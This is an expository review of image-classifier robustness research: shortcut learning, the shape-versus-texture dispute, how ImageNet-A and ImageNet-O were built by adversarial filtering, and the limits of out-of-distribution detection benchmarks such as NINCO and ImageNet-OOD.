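Training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them in steps to reduce a penalty, which is exp(−score) for a cow and exp(score) for a camel. Every picture has the same penalty at the start, so a first step of size one changes each weight by the average agreement between its cue and the label. Shape always agrees, so wₛ rises to 1. Background agrees in 90% of pictures and disagrees in 10%, so w_b rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A cow on grass now scores 1.8 and a cow on sand scores 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly,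 but the second only narrowly. If the sand in a test picture is twice as vivid, so that background is −2, the cow scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the model classifies it as a camel.

Longer training repairs this, but extremely slowly. Pictures that the classifier already gets right carry little penalty, so the corrections keep shrinking. In this example w_b settles near 1.1, while wₛ keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. It takes about 100,000 steps before w_b is a tenth of wₛ, and about six billion before it is a twentieth. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and prove that the more often the background agrees with the label, the longer the classifier depends on the background.

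The second mechanism, a geometric skew, would remain even if training went on forever. Such training would approach the classifier with the smallest weights that still scores every training picture correctly by a margin of at least 1. In the two-number example, that classifier ignores the background. But shape in real pictures is not a single number, and a classifier needs larger weights to fit more pictures, presumably because a larger collection includes more odd-looking cows. The weights are then smallest overall when the classifier uses the background for typical pictures and makes the shape weights just large enough for the exceptions, such as cows on sand.

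The group used this to derive a lower bound on the background weight. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If backgrounds are coded as +1 and −1, the background weight is at least 1 − 2√r. For example, if r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Swapping grass for sand then moves the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any picture that only just met the margin of 1.

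These proofs cover linear classifiers, and deep networks were tested only by experiment. In one experiment, the group added an artificial colour cue to small photographs, then duplicated the pictures where the cue agreed with the label until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicates add nothing new to fit, so only the statistical skew was present, and the network relied more on the cue. In another, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint, which was equally common for both animals. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more when every test picture was tinted green. The group traced this to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which a person would not notice.

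### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and co-authors reviewed such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Bell and Wang (2026) draw on that review in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* to state the general problem. A developer wants a function that gives any picture the right label, but cannot write it down precisely. Training finds one of the infinitely many functions that fit the training pictures, and the developer has only limited control over which one.

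Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the developer wanted. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but such a correlation can still be useful. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a bright night is a fair guide to the tide. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found four other reasons researchers object to a cue. It may be irrelevant to the task, fail on new data, differ from what a person would use, or cause harm. All four objections apply to a pneumonia classifier that relies on the metal token a hospital's technicians place on the patient.

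Relying on texture is less clearly a defect. The camera-trap network failed on new data, which almost anyone would call a defect, whereas the cue-conflict test mainly showed that networks differ from people. Skin texture is a real feature of elephants, and a network that relies on it may correctly classify nearly every image of an elephant.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test does not measure what networks rely on, because a network may follow texture when two cues disagree and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. They also object to how Geirhos and colleagues set up the test. The "texture" also contained colour and pieces of outline. It covered the whole image, including the background, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from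 every part of the picture. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

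The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model kept. A vision transformer is a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures from the web.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
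| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and almost three quarters when small pieces of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training considerably reduces this dependence.

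The objections to the cue-conflict images are good, but the new comparison has its own weakness. By the group's own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. One would expect the shuffle to reduce accuracy more, whatever the network relies on, because it is the harsher treatment. The group acknowledges that shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

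### Two replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for unequal damage. They described each picture with hand-made features and measured how well these separate the 16 categories by calculating J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They defined a treatment's damage as 1 − J(treated)/J(clean), which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with a grid distortion, which warps shape, at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs tested kept less accuracy under the blur, which again suggests that these networks rely on texture.

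This result doesn't settle the matter either. Jiang and colleagues changed the treatments as well as matching them, so the change, rather than the matching, may have reversed the conclusion. Their blur also damages shape. At a typical setting, one of their two measures of edge structure fell to 57% of its original value, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to missing outlines. Jiang and colleagues say that the conclusion depends on the treatments, models and features they chose.

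In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They also criticise the shape-bias formula, because a network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

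Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 20 classes, with clean images of each cue, and scored networks by how high the correct label ranked among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. But they chose classes in which both people and networks easily recognise the cue, so a balanced result is less surprising than it would be for arbitrary objects.

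At least some researchers now distinguish between which cue a network prefers and how much it relies on texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method makes a network choose shape more often in cue-conflict images, but describes this as a change in preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

### What holds on either reading

ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than people do when a cue is missing, whether it relies more on texture or on local shape. In the experiments by Burgert and colleagues, people kept more of their accuracy than every network under all four treatments, although CLIP came close. Both sides of the dispute also agree that a network's design doesn't fix the balance of cues it uses. Training on stylised pictures changed that balance in experiments from 2018, as did modern training methods in experiments from 2025. Among networks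 of the same design, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial images depended more on texture. The evidence on backgrounds doesn't depend on this dispute.

Shortcuts explain some of the earlier drops in accuracy better than others. ObjectNet's randomly chosen rooms break any link between an object and its usual setting, so a network that had learned such links would lose accuracy there. ImageNet-Sketch removes most texture and colour, but sketches are also unlike anything in the training data, so the missing texture and colour may not explain the whole drop. Geirhos and colleagues had the same concern about their silhouettes and outlines. The drop on ImageNetV2 is the hardest to explain this way. ImageNetV2 closely followed the original procedure, so grass should predict cows about as well there as in the original test set, and shortcuts do not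 obviously explain the 3.6-point drop that remained after the statistical correction.

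## Natural adversarial examples: how ImageNet-A was built and what it shows

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the test set ImageNet-A by downloading a large number of ordinary photographs, running a classifier on them and keeping only pictures it got wrong. This method is called adversarial filtering. The tests described so far used altered or newly collected photographs, chosen without first checking which ones a network would get wrong. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs, all unaltered. A standard network of the time got about 2% of them right, although people can recognise most of them.

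The 2% figure is easy to misread, because filtering guarantees a low score for the network used to filter the pictures and makes a low score likely for similar networks. Its meaning depends on how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the pictures.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing one with another would usually be a serious mistake, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Confusing Norwich terriers with Norfolk terriers, which ImageNet puts in separate classes, is a much smaller mistake. They left out rare classes such as the snow leopard, products that have changed a lot since 2012 such as the iPod, vague classes such as "spiral", common backdrops such as "valley", and groups that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house".

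For each class, the researchers downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They used labels and tags from the sites' users to give each picture a provisional class. ImageNet had too few test photographs for this, because some classes would have had no pictures left after filtering.

The researchers used two ResNet-50s to filter the photographs. Both were trained on ImageNet, but one was then trained further on only the 200 classes, while the other kept its 1,000 outputs, of which the researchers used only the relevant 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, which in the standard recipe are the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

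Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up far too often, so the group made a shortlist in which each appeared at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months choosing from the shortlist by hand. They kept clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The two networks' filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. The students picked 80 of these, though the group says they could have picked hundreds more with more time.

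About 11% of the dragonfly photographs survived the filter, but that is not ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies. The figure may be too high because some user labels are presumably wrong and some photographs may hardly show the insect. It also omits some errors, since a network in normal use sees a single crop and would fail on some of the pictures that the ten-crop rule removed.

### Scores on ImageNet-A

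The networks used for filtering score at or near zero by design, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch as a baseline. It classified 2.17% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 200 classes. Standard networks usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The group estimates that its students, who had memorised the class list, were roughly 90% accurate on ImageNet-A.

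The table compares the baseline with other training methods and designs. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny calculated changes. CutMix pastes a piece of one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion. ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection.

| Network | Difference from the baseline | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 2.17 |
| ResNet-50 | Pretrained on Places365, a large set of scenes | 1.56 |
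| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 1.68 |
| ResNet-50 | Trained on pictures with the textures of paintings | 2.30 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41 |
| AlexNet | Older design | 1.77 |
| ResNet-152 | Same family, more layers | 6.05 |
| Res2Net-152 | More layers and different building blocks | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base | A vision transformer | 28.2 |

Geirhos and colleagues had strengthened shape bias by training networks on pictures with painted textures, but this training raised scores on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Either texture is a minor cause of these mistakes, or a network can prefer shape in cue-conflict images and still make the same mistakes on real photographs.

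Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned the baseline on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 pictures or 30 per class, and tested it on the rest. It still got less than 2% right, and less than 5% when allowed five guesses. That is surprisingly poor, given that 20 labelled photographs per class had been enough to sort flowers fairly well with ImageNet features. One possible reason is that the limit on repeated confusions made the mistakes so varied that correcting one helps little with the next. Whatever the reason, the pictures do not seem to share a single quirk that a network can learn to allow for.

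The group concluded that better network designs were more promising than more labelled data, since ten times the data had added only about nine points. But DeiT's result doesn't isolate the effect of design, because its training included Mixup, which blends training pictures and had added about four points to a ResNet-50's score. Later results also weaken the conclusion, since the recent models that score above 90% had far more pretraining data as well as newer designs.

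### Why a score near 2% means shared mistakes

If a second network classified 90% of dragonfly photographs correctly, and its mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, it should do equally well on the 8,925 photographs that the filter misclassified, getting about 8,030 right. At the baseline's actual accuracy of 2.17%, it would get about 194 right.

So the mistakes cannot be independent. VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored 2.63% and 2.16%, even though their designs are quite different from ResNet-50's. Earlier research, from 2019, also found that separately trained networks share many more errors than one would expect from their accuracy alone (cited in Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*).

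Two weaknesses of this arithmetic matter little. First, the 90% comes from ImageNet photographs, and a typical iNaturalist dragonfly may be harder. But even a network that got only half of the iNaturalist dragonflies right should have scored about 50% on the survivors. Second, the finished set is not a random sample of the survivors, because students chose its images by hand from a shortlist. But they were looking for clear pictures, which should have made the set easier, if anything.

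A bigger problem is that some photographs are harder than others. Suppose that every network gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right and has a 2% chance of getting each of the other 100 right. Each network is then about 90% accurate. Filtering out the photographs that one network gets right leaves about 98 hard ones, and a second network gets about two of those right, even though the two networks' results on each hard photograph are independent. A score of 2% therefore shows that the same photographs are hard for different networks, and those photographs could be hard for everyone.

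If people get about 90% of the images right, most of the difficulty is specific to the networks. Peychev and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Geirhos and others, which found that CNNs make very similar errors to each other, but that their errors match people's barely more often than chance would predict. A more careful human test, described below, gives a figure lower than 90%, but people still do far better than the networks.

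### What the networks mistook for what

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several kinds of mistake. They did not count how many mistakes of each kind they found, so their list shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Some mistakes come from applying a visual concept too widely. A network might label a metal object a sundial, or label an image a harvestman, a spider-like animal with very long legs, wherever thin lines spread out from a point. It might mistake a bicycle or some circles for a tricycle, and a keyboard or calculator for a digital clock. Other mistakes seem to come from colour and texture. "Natural Adversarial Examples" describes a case in which a network confidently labelled an image a banana but gave the right answer once the colours had changed.

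Backgrounds and nearby objects also cause mistakes. Wood led the networks to answer "nail", snow led to "shovel", and a hummingbird feeder led to "hummingbird". Leafy branches tended to produce "capuchin", a monkey that people presumably often photograph in trees. *Noise or Signal* demonstrated the same kind of shortcut by swapping backgrounds, whereas these photographs were unedited.

The classifier's errors on a swimming alligator are harder to explain. Its predictions for different frames of the same scene included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, although the alligator hardly changes between frames. Neither an alligator nor water could reasonably be mistaken for any of these.

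### What choosing against one model does to the scores

Any set of pictures chosen because a particular network failed on them will make that network look worse than it is. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) showed how this affects other networks by plotting ImageNet-A scores against ImageNet scores for a large collection of models. The trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. For more accurate networks, each further point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

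Accuracy initially fell less on unfiltered test sets, and better models then recovered it more slowly. Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder test, and may only produce one that is hard for existing models. They mention Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language, as a similar case. The best model at first scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert, but two months later a new model called BERT scored 86%.

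Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a different filter to build *ImageNet-Hard*. They took photographs, sketches and corrupted images from existing ImageNet tests and kept only those that a large CLIP model got wrong, even when tested on each one at 324 combinations of zoom and position. The table compares the same networks' scores on that set and on ImageNet-A.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A, filtered with ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-Hard, filtered with CLIP (%) |
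|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 14.74 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.75 | 9.64 | 18.52 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 75.03 | 71.28 | 1.86 |

CLIP beats AlexNet by almost 70 points on ImageNet-A and loses to it on ImageNet-Hard. The ImageNet-Hard result doesn't show that AlexNet, a network from 2012, recognises objects better than CLIP does, and ResNet-50's lowest score in the ImageNet-A column calls for similar caution. ImageNet-Hard also has a higher rate of labelling errors than most tests, an estimated 14.7%, because the pictures that a good model gets wrong include many with wrong or debatable labels.

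Filtering a test set with one model also lowers the scores of closely related models. A slightly different version of the CLIP model used to filter ImageNet-Hard got 2.02% on it. In language tests, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering with a pretrained model disproportionately harms models built on it. Nearly all of them fell several places in the rankings.

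Object detectors show both the selection effect and the shared mistakes. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 7,934 images on which one detector, EfficientDet-D7, had made confident errors. Its average precision dropped from 53.4 on the usual test to 13.6, a loss of 74.5%. Faster R-CNN, a much weaker detector that was not used to select the images, dropped from 21.2 to 13.5, a loss of 36.3%. Images selected for EfficientDet-D7's errors therefore also lowered Faster R-CNN's score, but EfficientDet-D7 lost almost all of its lead and scored below a smaller EfficientDet model, which reached 15.0.

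Defenders of filtering reply that ordinary test sets overstate networks' abilities. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), filtering removes the examples that simple spurious cues can solve, so that researchers can see how models perform without those cues. This is only partly right, because the filter removes every picture that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, whether it recognised a cow by its shape or by the surrounding grass. The remaining pictures include some with misleading cues, such as snow that leads a model to predict a shovel, so ImageNet-A doesn't measure performance without shortcuts.

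A better reply to the selection objection is that networks that weren't used in the filtering make the same mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in language research, examples chosen to fool a strong model often did not fool weaker ones, whereas their photographs fooled both weaker and stronger networks. The objection therefore applies to the size of the gap but not to the mistakes the networks share.

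The selection also rules out any estimate of how often classifiers fail. The 80 dragonflies are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and results on them can't be extended to the other 81,333. Predicting how a classifier will do on new dragonfly photographs requires a random sample of such photographs. The selection makes it hard to compare designs as well. A transformer may score 28.2% because it recognises objects better or because its mistakes overlap less with ResNet-50's, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. AlexNet also differs from ResNet-50 but scores only 1.77%, so a different design isn't enough for a high score.

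### Small objects in large pictures

Many ImageNet-A pictures show a small animal or object surrounded by a lot of scenery. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) first noticed this in pictures of foxes and stingrays, as they describe in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. The foxes appeared much smaller than in ImageNet, and some of the stingrays lay on the shore. They suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused many of the failures. As a quick check, they made heat maps of the regions that most influenced a network's answers on 100 random pictures. In about 70% of the mistakes, those regions did not overlap the object.

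They then had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph, and gave the networks only what was inside the box. The volunteers dropped 127 photographs that showed several kinds of object or nothing they could recognise even when told the label, which left 7,373. One "ambulance" picture contained no ambulance. Faulty images cannot explain the low scores, because less than 2% of the pictures were dropped.

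| Network | Whole picture (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training | 44.73 | 59.63 |

ResNet-50's gain overstates the benefit of cropping, because the filter selected photographs on which this network failed at the usual framing, and almost any new framing would have raised its score from zero. But ResNeXt-101 was not used in the filtering and still gained 29 points, so the benefit is mostly real. For each of the six networks tested, cropping closed between a fifth and a third of the gap to the 90% that networks reach on ordinary photographs.

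Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object, because the network stretches every input to a fixed size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops that kept the objects at roughly their size in the whole picture. It scored 16.94%, compared with 25.17% on the enlarged crops, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from enlargement. Size mattered most for the smallest objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object took up about an eighth of the picture's width or height, accuracy rose from 7.60% at roughly the original size to 27.53% when Li and colleagues doubled the width and height of the crops.

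The objects in ImageNet-A may be small, but they are usually near the centre of the picture. When Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in on nine different positions, the centre worked best by a wide margin, with the worst position about 25 points behind. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the difference was no more than about 5 points. Enlarging every ImageNet-A picture and keeping the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.58%. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a network could therefore improve on this test by learning to look at the middle, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. ObjectNet has the same bias towards the centre.

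Taesiri and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 can classify 66.68% of ImageNet-A correctly if it only has to be right on one of 324 crops. This means very little, because guessing a different class each time would cover all 200 classes within 200 tries, and they give the chance level as 100%. Their test with the 36 most useful crops is more informative, since ResNet-50 reached 55.68% where guessing would give 18%. But they picked those 36 by looking at which crops had worked, and when the network is in use there is no way to tell which of the 36 answers is correct.

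When the network had to find the useful crop without help, the gains were small. Taesiri and colleagues adapted a method that adjusts the network to each test picture until its answers agree across 16 random close-ups. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 0.00% to 1.31%, and that of a better-trained ResNet-50 from 7.97% to 13.61%. Detectors do better because they learn to find objects. Li and colleagues trained one on top of ResNeXt-101 and reached 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the plain classifier on pictures of the same size. The detector had the advantage of training pictures with boxes showing where the object was.

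Whether a small fox is a fair test depends on how the classifier is used. In a detection system, another part of the program finds the fox and draws a box around it, so the classifier only has to name what is in the box. Most ImageNet classifiers work alone on whole photographs, so they have to recognise the fox even when it takes up little of the image.

To test object recognition separately from the effect of the background, Li and colleagues built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They dropped photographs with very small objects, filtered the crops again with a ResNet-50, and trimmed the remaining 3,286 so that each object filled about as much of the picture as it does in ImageNet. They also trained four people to recognise the 200 classes, using 600 ImageNet photographs, and required them to reach 90% on ordinary pictures. Two failed, and the other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 pictures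 from the new set. The best network scored 49.57% on the whole set.

This is better evidence than the original 90% estimate, because neither person had seen any ImageNet-A pictures before. But it comes from only two people, who took a version of the test that had been filtered a second time. Both people failed on the same 47 of the 600 pictures, and the networks also did worse on the pictures that people found hard. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the photographs themselves, but the best network still scored 27 points below the weaker person.

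### Which errors remain

Peychev and colleagues sorted the errors of 962 models with a program that tests possible explanations for each mistake, starting with the mildest, and stops at the first that fits. It first checks whether the true and predicted classes overlap in meaning, then whether they are so similar that an untrained person could confuse them, which it decides using 161 hand-made groups of similar classes. Next it checks whether the picture shows something ImageNet has no class for, so that the network predicted the closest class available, and finally whether the predicted class often appears in photographs alongside the true one. If no explanation fits, the program counts the mistake as a severe failure.

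This explains up to 85% of the best models' errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures, after the group has allowed for pictures that show several objects, but at most half of the errors on ImageNet-A. Of the 962 models, 801 scored below 30% on ImageNet-A, and weaker models had a larger share of unexplained errors.

Confusion between similar classes makes up as much as 47% of the errors on living things in ImageNet-A, compared with up to 88% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A lower figure is expected because ImageNet-A was designed to avoid such pairs, but a share as high as 47% suggests the design only partly worked. The 200 classes include 15 kinds of insect, three of them butterflies.

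Classes that often appear together explain at most 6.2% of the errors, but this figure probably underestimates how often backgrounds mislead networks. It seems to contradict the observations about wood, snow and branches, probably because of how Peychev and colleagues count. Their program attributes an error to a spurious correlation only if the true and predicted classes are among 1,019 pairs that appear together in ImageNet photographs. If a network labels a lizard on a plank "nail", the wood may well be the cause, but the program will miss it unless lizards and nails often share a picture. Some of the errors that the program could not explain are probably of this kind.

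The program also misses other explanations. Peychev and colleagues compared its results with experts' judgements of one accurate model's errors on ordinary ImageNet, and found that it classed 16.4% of the errors as severe failures even though the experts had found a reason for them. They had no expert judgements for ImageNet-A, so the true share of inexplicable mistakes there could be well below half for the best models. Still, the measured share falls steadily as accuracy rises, so the better models make fewer and milder mistakes on these photographs.

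## Confident answers about unknown objects

Every photograph in ImageNet-A shows a class the networks had learned, so a correct answer was always available. For an object outside those classes, like the garden's foxglove, any answer is wrong. A person could at least use low confidence as a sign to check the picture, but the confidence is often high.

### Why an unknown object can get a confident answer

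An ImageNet classifier has no output for "something else", so one of its known classes always comes out on top. The probability of that top class is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

Since a 2017 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, the standard way to flag answers that may be wrong has been to check the classifier's probability for its top answer. The user picks a threshold, accepts the answers above it and sends the rest to a person.

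Suppose a classifier's only classes are daisy, rose and tulip. For a photograph of a daisy, its final layer computes scores of 9, 5 and 4, and the softmax gives "daisy" a probability of 97.6%. A photograph of a foxglove matches none of the classes well and scores 3, −1 and −2. The softmax again gives "daisy" 97.6%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same for both photographs. If the foxglove had scored 3, 2.5 and 2, the top probability would have been 51%, and rejecting predictions below 80% would have caught the error. Such a threshold therefore works when an unknown object resembles several classes about equally, but fails when the object resembles one class slightly and the others even less.

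The highest raw score does separate the two photographs in this example, since 9 is well above 3. The max-logit method uses that score instead of the probability. Other methods, such as the Mahalanobis method, use the features. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a picture's features are from the average features of each class, allowing for how much features normally vary. Whether such methods beat the maximum softmax probability depends heavily on the test pictures.

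### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O as a companion to ImageNet-A. They started with the full ImageNet collection (ImageNet-22K) and removed the 1,000 standard classes. They then kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, a method called adversarial filtering, and chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. The full collection was gathered in the same way as the standard classes, so the ImageNet-O pictures should differ from standard ImageNet pictures mainly in what they show. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which is not a standard class, although triceratops is.

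The test mixes these 2,000 unknown pictures with 10,000 ordinary validation photographs from 200 known classes. It sorts all 12,000 from least to most confident and flags them as unknown one at a time. At any point, precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown pictures flagged so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is the average precision over all levels of recall.

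A perfect detector scores 100%. If confidence were unrelated to whether a picture was unknown, about 2,000 in every 12,000 flagged pictures would be unknown, however many were flagged, so the chance level is 16.67%. The worst possible order, with every known picture flagged before the first unknown one, would score about 9%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance. AlexNet scored 15.4% and ResNet-152 scored 18.0%. The best network, the vision transformer DeiT-base, scored 24.8%. Max-logit did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability across more than ten models.

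Much of ResNet-50's low score comes from how the images were selected, as on ImageNet-A, so the test doesn't measure how often unknown objects get confident answers in general. But AlexNet and VGG-16 also scored at about chance, so pictures that make one network wrongly confident tend to do the same to others.

### Known objects in the unknown-class tests

A test of this kind works only if its pictures contain nothing from the known classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets and found that many contained objects from those classes. The share was 20.2% in ImageNet-O, 57.0% in a set of species and 59.5% in a set of places. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as pickle with ImageNet's cucumber. Other pictures happened to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife. The ImageNet-O figure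 may overstate the problem in the original test, which used only 200 classes, because Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from all 1,000.

These faults penalise better models. One picture shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently identified the oranges, which counted as an error because the picture was supposed to contain only unknown objects. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as correctly flagging it as unknown. In the species set, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent errors contained a known object.

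The group's replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and the three researchers inspected every picture themselves. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of known pictures, then measured the share of unknown pictures it also accepted. The table gives that share averaged over the 64 classes, so lower is better.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Best of 11 methods (%) |
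|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 72.4 | 85.9 | 62.1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B), trained on ImageNet only | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B), pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Suppose the botanical garden has 3,000 pictures, and a third of them show plants that are not on its list. A detector like the ResNet-50 in the first column would accept 1,900 pictures of known plants and 724 of unknown ones, so 28% of the accepted answers would be about unknown plants. With the best detector in the table, the share would be 13%.

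The cleaner test changed which methods looked best. On the older sets, transformers pretrained with CLIP had the most useful softmax confidence, but on NINCO they fell behind ConvNeXt-B. For the pretrained transformer in the last row, the Mahalanobis method overtook ViM, which combines the raw scores with a measure of how unusual the features are. ImageNet-21K includes some of NINCO's "unknown" classes, so networks pretrained on it had already seen them, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in the benefit of pretraining between these classes and the rest.

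Even the best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Some methods also failed on easy images. With the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis method accepted all of a set of plain black images, such as a broken camera might produce, while the maximum softmax probability method rejected them all.

### A new object or only a new look

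More than half of NINCO's classes come from the wildlife site iNaturalist, and a detector might flag these pictures because they look different from ImageNet's, not because the animal is new. To separate these two causes, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* from the full ImageNet collection. They removed every class that includes or belongs to a known one. They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's categories for them overlap in confusing ways. They then spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six removing mislabelled pictures. The final dataset has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

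They compared it with OpenImage-O, an unknown-class set from a different source, using 13 CNNs trained only on ImageNet. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random picture from a known class gets a higher score than a random picture from an unknown class, so 50% is chance. The last column of the table shows how well the same scores separate correct answers from all the others, including mistakes on known classes. ASH is a method that alters the features before the final layer.

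| Method | Unknown classes, OpenImage-O (%) | Unknown classes, ImageNet-OOD (%) | Any wrong answer, ImageNet-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

On OpenImage-O, the newer methods appear 3 to 5 points better than the baseline. On ImageNet-OOD, that lead shrinks to 0.7 points for max-logit and disappears for the other two. Much of the apparent progress on unknown objects probably came from the methods' sensitivity to how pictures look.

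Two smaller experiments support this. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ViM had rated the original photograph more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, but it rated the enlarged one more familiar than only 62%. Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on networks with random weights, which have not learned any classes. Several methods still flagged blurred pictures as unknown more often than chance, but they did not do so for the pictures in ImageNet-OOD.

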